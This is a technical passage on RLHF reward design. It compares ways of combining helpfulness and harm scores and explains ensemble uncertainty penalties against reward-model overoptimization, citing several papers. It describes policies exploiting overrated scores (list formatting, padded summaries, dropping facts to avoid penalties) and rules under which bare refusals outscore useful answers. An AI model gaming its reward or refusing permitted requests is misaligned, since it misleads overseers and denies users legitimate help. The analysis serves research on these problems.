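In the car theft example, the refusal scores highest if the prompt is tagged, because only safety counts. If the prompt isn't tagged, the full instructions score highest, because all three answers are above the threshold and so only helpfulness counts. The general account doesn't score highest in either case. In practice it might do better on a tagged prompt, because Meta's safety score didn't measure only harm. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, so annotators had to choose between them on other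 grounds. Meta also mixed some helpfulness comparisons into the safety model's training data.

The switch makes the reward change abruptly at a safety score of 0.15. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets 0.95 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. An unsafe answer above the threshold on an untagged prompt is rewarded for helpfulness alone.

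The rule also compares scores that measure different things. On an untagged prompt, a refusal that gets its helpfulness score of 0.1 ranks below a dangerous answer that gets its safety score of 0.12.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI later used a method for GPT-5 that judges the answer more than the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the need for it with two versions of a question about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the neutral version in full and refused the other. Yuan and colleagues call such requests dual-use because they seem legitimate but a detailed answer could help someone do harm.

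Their training uses the reward

r = h · s

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A fully compliant answer gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline violations of low severity fall in between. An answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked. It can also be indirectly helpful, for example by refusing with clear reasons and suggesting useful alternatives. An answer that does well on either gets a high helpfulness score.

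OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the assistant refused requests for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier to commit, so the assistant may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars. It should still refuse when the user states a clear intent to do harm.

With the scores in the car theft example, the refusal gets 0.10, the general account 0.57 and the full instructions 0.30. The general account ranks first without any tuning of weights, although different scores could change the ranking. A refusal that included a reason and an offer to help secure a car might have a helpfulness score of 0.5, and it would then rank above the full instructions.

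Because the helpfulness score h cannot exceed 1, an answer's reward cannot exceed its safety score. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 therefore earns a higher reward than any answer with a safety score below 0.6, however helpful. If the only safe option is a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1, an answer with a safety score of 0.2 can earn a higher reward. Rewarding constructive refusals thus discourages harm as well as evasiveness.

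A weakness of multiplying the scores is that a completely useless but harmless answer gets zero, the same as a dangerous one. The reward therefore doesn't favor the harmless answer. Subtracting a harm cost instead would favor it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. Another model graded four answers from each to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

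In the controlled experiment, safety on dual-use prompts improved, and there was a small but significant gain in the helpfulness of safe answers. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate on these prompts was nine percentage points higher than o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking was also more capable than o3, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method.

In the controlled experiment, the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, and safety advice or good alternatives get more, which is close to what the training rewarded. Ratings from outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy are more convincing. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful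 in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, safety got slightly worse on malicious requests, and the researchers think these extra failures were probably mild. That would fit a rule that gives partial credit for mild violations, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

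Sparrow had used a product earlier, though not as its training reward. When choosing among finished replies, Glaese and colleagues multiplied a preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores:

R = σ(preference − average preference) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The root makes this product lenient. If pᵢ is 0.01 for one rule and 1 for the other 22, the second factor is still 0.82. A reply with those probabilities and a preference score one point above average would score 0.60, more than the 0.50 for a reply with an average preference score that follows every rule.

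### How much harm can helpfulness buy off?

All of these rules allow some exchange of harm for helpfulness, but they put different limits on it.

| Rule | When can a more helpful answer beat a safer one? |
|---|---|
| Sum | Whenever its lead in helpfulness exceeds the weighted difference in harm |
| Switch | Freely on untagged prompts, as long as its safety score stays above the threshold |
| Product | When the violation is mild; never when its safety score is zero |
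| Limit on average harm | When other answers are safe enough to keep the average within the limit |
| Limit on every answer | Only when both answers meet the limit |

Anthropic's blended score isn't in the table because its limit, if any, depends on what the reward model learned. The Lagrangian method limits average harm by adding the scores with an adjustable weight, so at any given moment it treats each answer as a weighted sum would.

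A sum could also rule out serious harm if its scores were bounded and its weight on safety were large enough. But a large weight magnifies tiny differences in safety, which is why the refusal scored higher than the general account when w was above 10. Under the product, the effect of losing safety depends on how helpful the answer is. Losing 0.1 of safety lowers the reward by 0.1 points for the full instructions but by only 0.01 for the bare refusal. Severe harm can therefore eliminate the reward of a very helpful answer, while a trivial difference in safety has little effect.

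Trading some safety for helpfulness is probably desirable. Useful answers about medicines, power tools or computer security often carry a little risk, and a rule that allowed none would favour refusal. Multiplying the two scores handles this trade-off sensibly only if the safety score reflects severity well. If a dangerous answer is mistakenly given a safety score of 0.7, it can beat a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6.

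### Where uncertainty enters

None of the four companies' rules deducts points separately for a scoring model's lack of knowledge, but doubt can still affect the scores. Suppose OpenAI's rule-based rewards give the statement "this answer contains disallowed content" a weight of −4. If the grading model gives the statement a probability of 50%, the answer loses two points, whether the content is truly borderline or the grading model has never seen anything like it. The safety score in Yuan and colleagues' product is similarly ambiguous. A violation can score zero for being either severe or definite, so an intermediate score could mean either mild harm or doubtful harm.

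Developers used these rules for past assistants and may have changed them since. Yuan and colleagues explain the ends of their safety scale but not how they assign the values in between, and their main results give no refusal rate for harmless requests. They say Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful, but gives no explicit combined score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that research has continued to move beyond bare refusals, and proposes a way to keep refusals but make them more constructive. These sources don't establish which reward the newest assistants use, or whether any developer now includes an uncertainty penalty.

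Bai and colleagues tested unfamiliarity as a way to filter requests, not as part of the training reward. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation in the model lay from those of ordinary requests for help, and proposed rejecting prompts that were too far away. Without any harmful examples, their best detector ranked a harmful prompt as stranger than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94%. Those ten examples also brought a 13-million-parameter model to 86%, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model that had seen none. The test compared harmful prompts with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how many strange but harmless requests the filter would reject.

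## How does a penalty for the reward model's ignorance work, and what does it discourage?

Developers use an uncertainty penalty to keep training from favouring answers that the reward model overrates, including harmless ones. They usually score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and discount a high score when the models disagree.

### Why training finds overrated answers

Suppose 100 answers to a question are all equally good, with a true quality of 0, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Across all 100 answers, the errors roughly cancel out. But the highest-scoring answer will typically score about 2.5, and all of that is error. With 10,000 answers, the top score is typically about 3.9. The more answers a developer searches, the larger the error in the top score tends to be. Reinforcement learning searches differently, but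 it also makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they deserve their scores.

This is how real quality can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Studying it with human judges is expensive because they would have to rate new answers at every stage of training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a substitute that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had introduced. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and labels the comparisons. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. Researchers can then score any answer with the gold model and treat its score as the true quality. Gao and his colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it.

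### Three ways to combine several scores

Coste and colleagues kept this set-up but trained an ensemble of small reward models. They compared three rules for turning the members' scores into a single reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean − λ · variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

The third rule is the uncertainty penalty from the start of the report, with the variance as the measure of uncertainty. Here is how the rules treat two invented answers to a tax question, with λ at 0.5:

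| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 from every member | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A, and the two cautious rules favour B. Choosing B prevents a mistake if A contains an error that only the fifth member detected, but it gives the user the worse answer if the fifth member is wrong.

The lowest-score rule has no weight to tune, and it prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. It can also be very harsh, since a single low score outweighs any number of high ones. The mean doesn't give the same protection, because one badly mistaken member can raise it.

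The members' scores can be compared only if they share a common zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two reward models can agree completely and still have different zeros. One might score a pair of answers 2 and 1 while the other scores them 12 and 11. The lowest score would then always come from the first model, and the variance would be 25 for both answers even though the models agree. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero.

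### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues used models that were small even by 2023 standards. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data but with different random starting points and a different order of examples. Because human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped.

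The first tests used best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce quality. Disagreement within the ensemble was also consistent with the theory. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the uncertainty penalty.

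The percentage gains are hard to interpret, since they depend on where the gold model's scale happens to put zero. Win rates are clearer. The following figures show how often each method's answer had a higher gold score than the answer from a single reward model, with a quarter of the labels flipped and λ at 0.5:

| Size of reward models | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, penalty |
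|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging several models, and the penalty added fairly little. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added more, seven or eight points. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, also found only small differences between the rules for combining scores. The mean was usually the best or close to it in their best-of-n tests, and they judged the lowest-score rule inferior overall. A developer can therefore get part of an ensemble's protection without penalizing any answer for uncertainty.

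### Two later versions

Running five full reward models takes a lot of computing power. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains five small sets of add-on parameters for one shared model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a reward model of seven billion parameters, this meant training only 1.25% as many parameters as the model contains. Add-ons to the same model tend to give similar scores, so the paper adds a training term that encourages their scores to differ.

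Their method, UP-RLHF, trains the policy on

r(x, y) − β₁ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β₂ · u(x, y)

where r is the ensemble's mean score and u is the standard deviation of its scores. The middle term is the familiar KL penalty. Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weak exactly where developers need it. Suppose that the policy and the reference policy both give a bad answer a probability of one in a million, and training happens to draw it. The logarithm is zero, so the answer costs nothing however odd it is. If the reward model overrates it, training starts to make it more common. The ensemble's disagreement can lower its score from the first time it comes up.

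They tested the method on summarizing forum posts and on answering questions. To judge the results, they used a larger reward model for the summaries and a smaller one trained on more data for the answers. On the summaries, training on the ensemble's mean still led to marked overoptimization, and the penalty removed it. UP-RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF on both tasks. The reward models remained poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence didn't match how often they were right. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the standard calibration error fell from 0.515 to 0.485, where zero is perfect. This figure depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores, and it measures confidence about pairs of answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of u.

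Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and multiply the KL penalty by the variance:

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The policy can move freely towards answers whose scores are reliable but pays more to move towards doubtful ones. They give the resulting policy as

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / (β · σ²(x, y)))

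This is exact only if the variance is the same for every answer, but it shows the direction of the effect. With β at 1, an answer with a reward of 2 gets a factor of 7.4 if its variance is 1, but only 1.6 if its variance is 4. For a reward of −2, the factors are 0.14 and 0.61, so the more uncertain answer is marked down less. Dividing by the variance is therefore a milder form of caution than subtracting a penalty, because it shrinks bad scores as well as good ones, while a subtracted penalty always counts against an unfamiliar answer.

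In their main test of reward-model uncertainty, Banerjee and colleagues used an ensemble of ten reward models and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with each method. The average "true" reward, which was again the score of a larger reward model, was statistically the same, at 0.34 for the variance-aware policies and 0.31 for the ordinary ones. But the variance-aware policies were much more consistent, and only 5% of them did worse than the reference policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

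The other six tests measured a different kind of uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues asked a large language model to imagine a diverse population judging the aesthetic value of a text, and to return a wide range of scores if those people would disagree. They then used the width of that range in the same formula. These tests show that the method also makes training more stable when the range reflects differences in taste, which more data about the text would not remove.

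### One formula behind the three rules

The three ensemble rules began as rules of thumb. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that all three follow from one formula. They start with a distribution p of possible rewards for an answer, for instance the scores of an ensemble's members, each equally likely. Next they imagine an opponent who can replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average reward worse, but who pays for departing from p. The effective reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach:

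minimum over Q of: (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The solution uses the same trick as the derivation of the best policy for a fixed harm cost. Define

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, with Z = E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = −β log(Q*(r) / p(r)) − β log Z

Substitute this for r in the expression to be minimized. The terms in p cancel, and what remains is

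−β log Z + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

As before, the KL term is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions match, so the lowest value is

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). The other two rules are the extremes. If β is very large, the opponent can't change the weights, and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the opponent can change the weights with nearly no restriction and puts all the weight on the lowest score.

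Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an ensemble of ten in which eight members rate an answer highly and two flag it. If the eight give it 3 and the two give it −2, the mean is 2, the lowest score is −2 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |

At a β of 0.25, the bell-curve version gives −6, although no member scored the answer below −2. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the ensemble could justify such a value. They still recommend this version as the default for small ensembles, because one can learn little about the finer shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

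The argument is purely theoretical, and its advice on λ is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL penalty of 0.01 and a λ of 0.5. If the opponent's β equals the KL penalty, as Hahami and colleagues assume for simplicity, λ should have been 50. They allow β and the KL penalty to differ, but then the developer still has to choose a weight. They also suggest that a freely chosen λ may have been compensating for badly calibrated variances. One likely cause of poor calibration is that ordinary training records only which response won each comparison, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label. Asking labellers how confident they are would preserve the difference.

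The same paper also derives the opposite result. If the developer averages over the possible rewards in a Bayesian way, with no opponent, an answer's effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises it. Whether uncertainty counts against an answer therefore depends on the developer's aim, and the penalty comes from choosing to prepare for the worst.

### Harmless novelty and hidden error

The effective reward depends only on the distribution of scores. Suppose eight of ten reward models give 3 to excellent advice on repairing a 1930s harmonium, and two give it −2 because their training data contained nothing like it. Another answer explains a tax rule fluently but includes an invented exemption, and only two of the ten models mark it down, giving it −2 while the rest give it 3. Both answers get an effective reward of −0.42 at a β of 1. To treat them differently, a developer would need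 information that isn't in the scores, such as a label from someone who knows about harmoniums.

Reward models can give different scores even to a plain factual answer. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Part of that spread may come from different zero points, but a variance penalty would still lower the answer's reward because of it.

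Defenders of the penalty can reply that unfamiliar answers are where overrating is most likely, so they deserve more suspicion. This is a good reply, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error. The best estimate of an answer's quality is then

score / (1 + variance of the error)

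If a familiar answer and an unfamiliar one both score 2.5, but their error variances are 0.25 and 4, the best estimates of their true rewards are 2.0 and 0.5. Anyone who treated the two scores as equally reliable would choose too many bad answers. The experiments are consistent with this, since disagreement among the reward models grew during training as the policy moved towards answers that some of them overrated.

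However, a penalty may lower a score by more than the calculation justifies. The calculation pulls an uncertain score towards the average, but never past it. In the opening section's example, the harmonium advice had a score of 2 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and a stock refusal had a score of −1 with an uncertainty of 0.1. If those uncertainties are standard deviations, the best estimates are about 0.6 and −1.0, so the advice stays ahead. Subtracting a penalty put the refusal ahead once λ passed about 2.1. A developer could justify a penalty that large by showing with measurements that unfamiliar answers are worse on average, or by arguing that a bad answer matters more than a missed good one. The second argument is a judgement about how much harm a bad answer would do, and poor advice about a harmonium does little.

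### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models reveals an error only if at least one of them avoids it. To see how often that happens, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds. They turned each one into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models built on different base models picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

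This made it possible to compare two kinds of ensemble. In one, all five members came from the same base model. In the other, each had its own. On summaries of forum posts, best-of-n selection with the largest reward models produced these win rates against the starting policy:

| Scoring | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with a shared base model | 87.3% |
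| Ensemble with separate base models | 90.0% |

Using separate base models helped because the ensemble's members shared fewer errors, but they still shared some. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly 50%, although labellers had shown no preference for lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer stretches of the original post. All the reward models gave these changed answers higher scores, and so did the ensemble.

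Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated these failures using the mean score, but an uncertainty penalty would do little better against them. If five models all give a rambling answer a 3, the variance is zero and nothing is deducted. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement is therefore only a rough guide to whether an answer is unfamiliar, and a less reliable guide to whether it is wrong. A very strange answer can escape the penalty, while the correct answer about Superman may not.

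The choice of judge also affects how much overoptimization an experiment finds. Eisenstein and colleagues found more when the judge was a separate language model than when it was a reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Presumably that reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores were correct by definition, so any quirks in them counted as true quality.

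Later researchers have looked for cheaper or more varied ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several attempts, including ensembles whose members share most of their network, and reward models made by averaging the parameters of other reward models. Sharing more of the network saves money, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it makes members more likely to make the same errors. This is why Zhai and colleagues had to train their add-ons to differ.

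### Do penalized models give less informative answers?

If an uncertainty penalty discourages harmless novelty, the policy should produce blander answers, more hedging or more refusals. Coste, Zhai and Banerjee and their colleagues don't test this in their main results. They report reward scores, win rates and measures of spread, but they don't count refusals or measure how much information the answers contain. Tasks such as summarizing a forum post also give a policy little reason to refuse.

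Zhai and colleagues come closest to reporting such an effect. The penalty raised the gold score but lowered the ensemble's score. They suggest that the penalty keeps the policy from exploring unfamiliar answers, "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality", and they list excessive caution about good answers as a possible limitation. This reading is plausible, but it rests on one pair of curves, and they didn't check how many of the lost answers were good.

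Eisenstein and colleagues measured a loss of information in a different setting. When they trained a model to write factually consistent summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained far fewer numbers, which left fewer ways to be wrong. This happened with the policy trained on the ensemble's mean and with the policies trained on single members, so the cause was the reward for factuality, not a penalty for uncertainty. The result still shows how a policy can avoid a penalized error by leaving things out.

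The few sample answers that Coste and colleagues published are mixed. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the cloud was the future of technology. With the uncertainty penalty, best-of-n selection chose a comparison with a stack of pancakes, so the penalty didn't rule out a fanciful answer. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the single-model policy repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma a major hub. The policy trained with the penalty repeated itself much less, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Small reward models probably lack information about the airport's location, and they can all fail to mark down the same false statement.

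### A limit on the reward

Safe RLHF enforces its limit on harm with a multiplier that rises and falls during training. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics to guard against overrating by the reward model, in a system that has no harm score.

They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality with a separate average of other text-quality measures. As training raised either score, this estimate improved at first and then declined. They call the turning point a proxy point and set their limits there.

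Their most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each score at its proxy point. Each score has its own multiplier, which rises while the score is below its proxy point, so training pushes the score up. If the score goes above that point, the multiplier falls and can eventually become negative, which pushes the score back down. This version ended with better quality than ordinary training with a KL penalty and remained more stable when the researchers trained three times as long. Moving the limits 10% up or down made the results worse.

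The test was small and used no human judges. The method also requires some access to true quality, because the developer must find where each score stops being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues first used ten training runs to find these limits. They later found a way to do this within a single run, but it still needs occasional checks against the true measure.

A developer can therefore use either mathematical form for either kind of caution:

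| | Against harm | Against overrating |
|---|---|---|
| **Deduction** | Subtract a fixed multiple of the harm cost | Subtract a multiple of the ensemble's variance |
| **Limit** | Safe RLHF's limit on average harm | Moskovitz and colleagues' proxy points |

You can tell which kind of caution a developer had in mind from what the limited or deducted quantity measures, but not from the multiplier alone. The two methods in the right-hand column also discourage different answers. The variance penalty lowers the score of the harmonium advice because the reward models disagree about it. A limit on the average score doesn't single out unfamiliar answers. But once the average passes the proxy point, the multiplier can turn negative, and training then discourages high-scoring answers of every kind, including those that deserve their scores.

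## What changes when the uncertainty penalty falls on helpfulness, on harm or on both?

A developer can use uncertainty to lower an answer's helpfulness score, to raise its estimated harm, or to lower a single score that merges the two. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles without making anything dangerous, and the assistant has five candidate answers:

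| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss cleaning chemicals | 0.5 ± 0.1 | −2.0 ± 0.1 |
| Stock answer | Use one product, never mix bleach with anything, open a window | 2.0 ± 0.3 | −1.5 ± 0.2 |
| Sticker plan | The usual facts about what not to mix, taught by putting coloured stickers on the user's own bottles | 3.0 ± 1.5 | −1.0 ± 0.3 |
| Vinegar tip | Add vinegar to bleach, a common tip that produces chlorine gas | 3.5 ± 0.3 | +2.0 ± 0.3 |
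| Pond powder | Scrub the tiles with a little-known pond treatment | 3.2 ± 1.5 | −0.5 ± 1.5 |

Each entry gives an ensemble's average score, then the standard deviation of its members' scores. A harm score above zero counts as harmful, as in Safe RLHF. Helpfulness scores for the sticker plan vary across the scoring models because they were trained on nothing like it, but its harm scores are consistently below zero because its facts are ordinary. For the pond powder, both helpfulness and harm scores vary.

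### Six rules and their winners

Each of the six rules below picks the answer with the highest score. Rules with an uncertainty penalty subtract the variance (the standard deviation squared), as the ensemble methods do, with a weight of 1. The upper bound on harm is the average plus one standard deviation. Winning scores are in bold.

| Rule | Refusal | Stock answer | Sticker plan | Vinegar tip | Pond powder |
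|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness − harm − both variances | 2.48 | **3.37** | 1.66 | 1.32 | −0.80 |
| Helpfulness − its variance, no harm limit | 0.49 | 1.91 | 0.75 | **3.41** | 0.95 |
| Helpfulness, if average harm ≤ 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | excluded | **3.20** |
| Helpfulness, if upper bound on harm ≤ 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | **3.00** | excluded | excluded |
| Helpfulness − its variance, if upper bound ≤ 0 | 0.49 | **1.91** | 0.75 | excluded | excluded |
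| Helpfulness, if upper bound ≤ 0, with the sticker plan's harm at −1.0 ± 1.5 | 0.50 | **2.00** | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The first rule merges everything into one score. The sticker plan would score highest, at 4.0, without the variances, but including them puts it below both the stock answer and the refusal. The user still gets safe advice, but only because a stock answer exists. For an unusual question with no stock answer, the refusal would score highest.

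If the developer deducts the variance from helpfulness and sets no harm limit, the vinegar tip wins because the reward models know it well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar penalty when choosing among finished answers, and proves a limit on how far the chosen answer can fall short of the best one. The usual argument for such limits is short. Suppose every true score lies within a known margin of its estimate, and the developer picks the answer with the highest estimate minus margin. Then

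true score of chosen ≥ estimate of chosen − its margin ≥ estimate of best − its margin ≥ true score of best − 2 · (margin of best)

The loss is at most twice the best answer's margin, so the guarantee is weakest when the best answer is unfamiliar. The guarantee also covers only what the reward model measures. If the model measures only helpfulness, the guarantee doesn't cover harms such as chlorine gas.

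A limit on average harm excludes the vinegar tip but lets the pond powder win. If the errors follow a bell curve, the pond powder has about a 37% chance of being harmful, compared with well under 1% for the sticker plan. Applying the limit to the upper bound instead excludes the pond powder, so the sticker plan wins. Any margin from 0.34 to 3.3 standard deviations gives the same winner. Bounds like this can also support formal guarantees, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) finds lacking in Safe RLHF.

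If we again deduct the variance from helpfulness but keep the upper bound, the stock answer returns, although the sticker plan now stays ahead of the refusal. In the last row, the only change is greater uncertainty in the cost models' estimates of the sticker plan's harm. This raises the plan's upper bound from −0.7 to 0.5, so the limit excludes it.

### When does a refusal win?

Let m be an answer's average merged score (helpfulness minus harm), v the sum of its two variances, and λ the weight of the penalty. The refusal scores higher than another answer when

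m(refusal) − λ · v(refusal) > m(answer) − λ · v(answer)

or, rearranged,

m(answer) − m(refusal) < λ · (v(answer) − v(refusal))

A refusal therefore wins when the other answer's advantage in average score is smaller than λ times its extra variance. The sticker plan has an advantage of 1.5 and an extra variance of 2.32, so it loses to the refusal once λ passes 0.65. The stock answer has an advantage of only 1.0, but its extra variance is 0.11, so it doesn't lose to the refusal until λ passes 9.

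In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty penalty changes the odds of each response rather than determining which one is chosen. If both λ and the KL weight β are 1, the penalty multiplies the odds of the refusal over the sticker plan by about ten.

With a separate limit on harm and the same deduction from helpfulness, the refusal scores higher than the sticker plan only when λ exceeds 1.12. Uncertainty about the sticker plan's harm explains little of this improvement, because it adds only 0.09 to the variance. The main reason is that the merged score gives the refusal an extra point for having a harm score of −2 instead of −1, while a limit at zero gives no credit for scores further below it.

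That extra credit may not reflect a real difference in danger. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on comparisons has to give one of two answers a higher cost even if both are harmless. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show how strongly harm comparisons can favour refusals. They trained small reward models only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The models ranked the proper answer first only 5.76% of the time. These models had no labels separating harmful answers from harmless ones, so the result doesn't apply directly to a cost model like Safe RLHF's.

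### The variance of a merged score

Adding the two variances is correct only if errors about helpfulness and errors about harm are unrelated. Suppose the merged score is r − wc, where r is helpfulness, c is harm and w is the weight on harm. Its error is the error in r minus w times the error in c. Squaring this and averaging gives

Var(r − wc) = Var(r) + w² · Var(c) − 2w · Cov(r, c)

The covariance, Cov(r, c), is the average product of the two errors. It is positive if the ensemble members that overrate an answer's helpfulness also tend to overrate its harm, in which case the errors partly cancel in the merged score.

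This cancellation can hide doubt about harm, which matters most. Suppose half of the ensemble gives the pond powder 4.7 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harm, while the other half gives it 1.7 and −2.0. The averages and standard deviations match the table, and half the members rate the answer as harmful. But every member's merged score is 3.7, so the variance is zero and the penalty disappears. If errors on all five answers were perfectly correlated like this, the pond powder would beat the stock answer by 3.7 to 3.49. This case is extreme, since the pond powder wins only if the correlation is above about 0.95. If the errors were perfectly correlated in the opposite direction, its variance would be 9, twice the sum of the two separate variances. A developer can avoid the problem by checking the spread of the harm scores separately.

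Some researchers simply add the variances. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that returns an average and a variance for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They assume that the attributes are independent and use the sum of the variances to measure how much human preferences vary. To measure uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, they use the disagreement among three such models.

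The assumption that errors in the helpfulness and harm scores are independent is doubtful. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that the covariances among quality attributes usually have a positive sum, because better answers tend to be more helpful, correct and coherent together. But those covariances describe how scores vary across answers, while an uncertainty penalty depends on how errors are correlated on the same answer. Harm may also behave differently from the other attributes.

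Tanwar and Atanasova's work offers indirect evidence that errors about helpfulness and harm could be linked. They trained 54 reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, and identified the neurons most active for each objective. Nearly half of these neurons were shared by the two objectives. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-objective models into a mixed one, the mixed model's behaviour shifted in opposite directions, depending on which model the activity came from. Two scores that rely on the same neurons could easily have correlated errors, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the covariance of those errors would be positive or negative.

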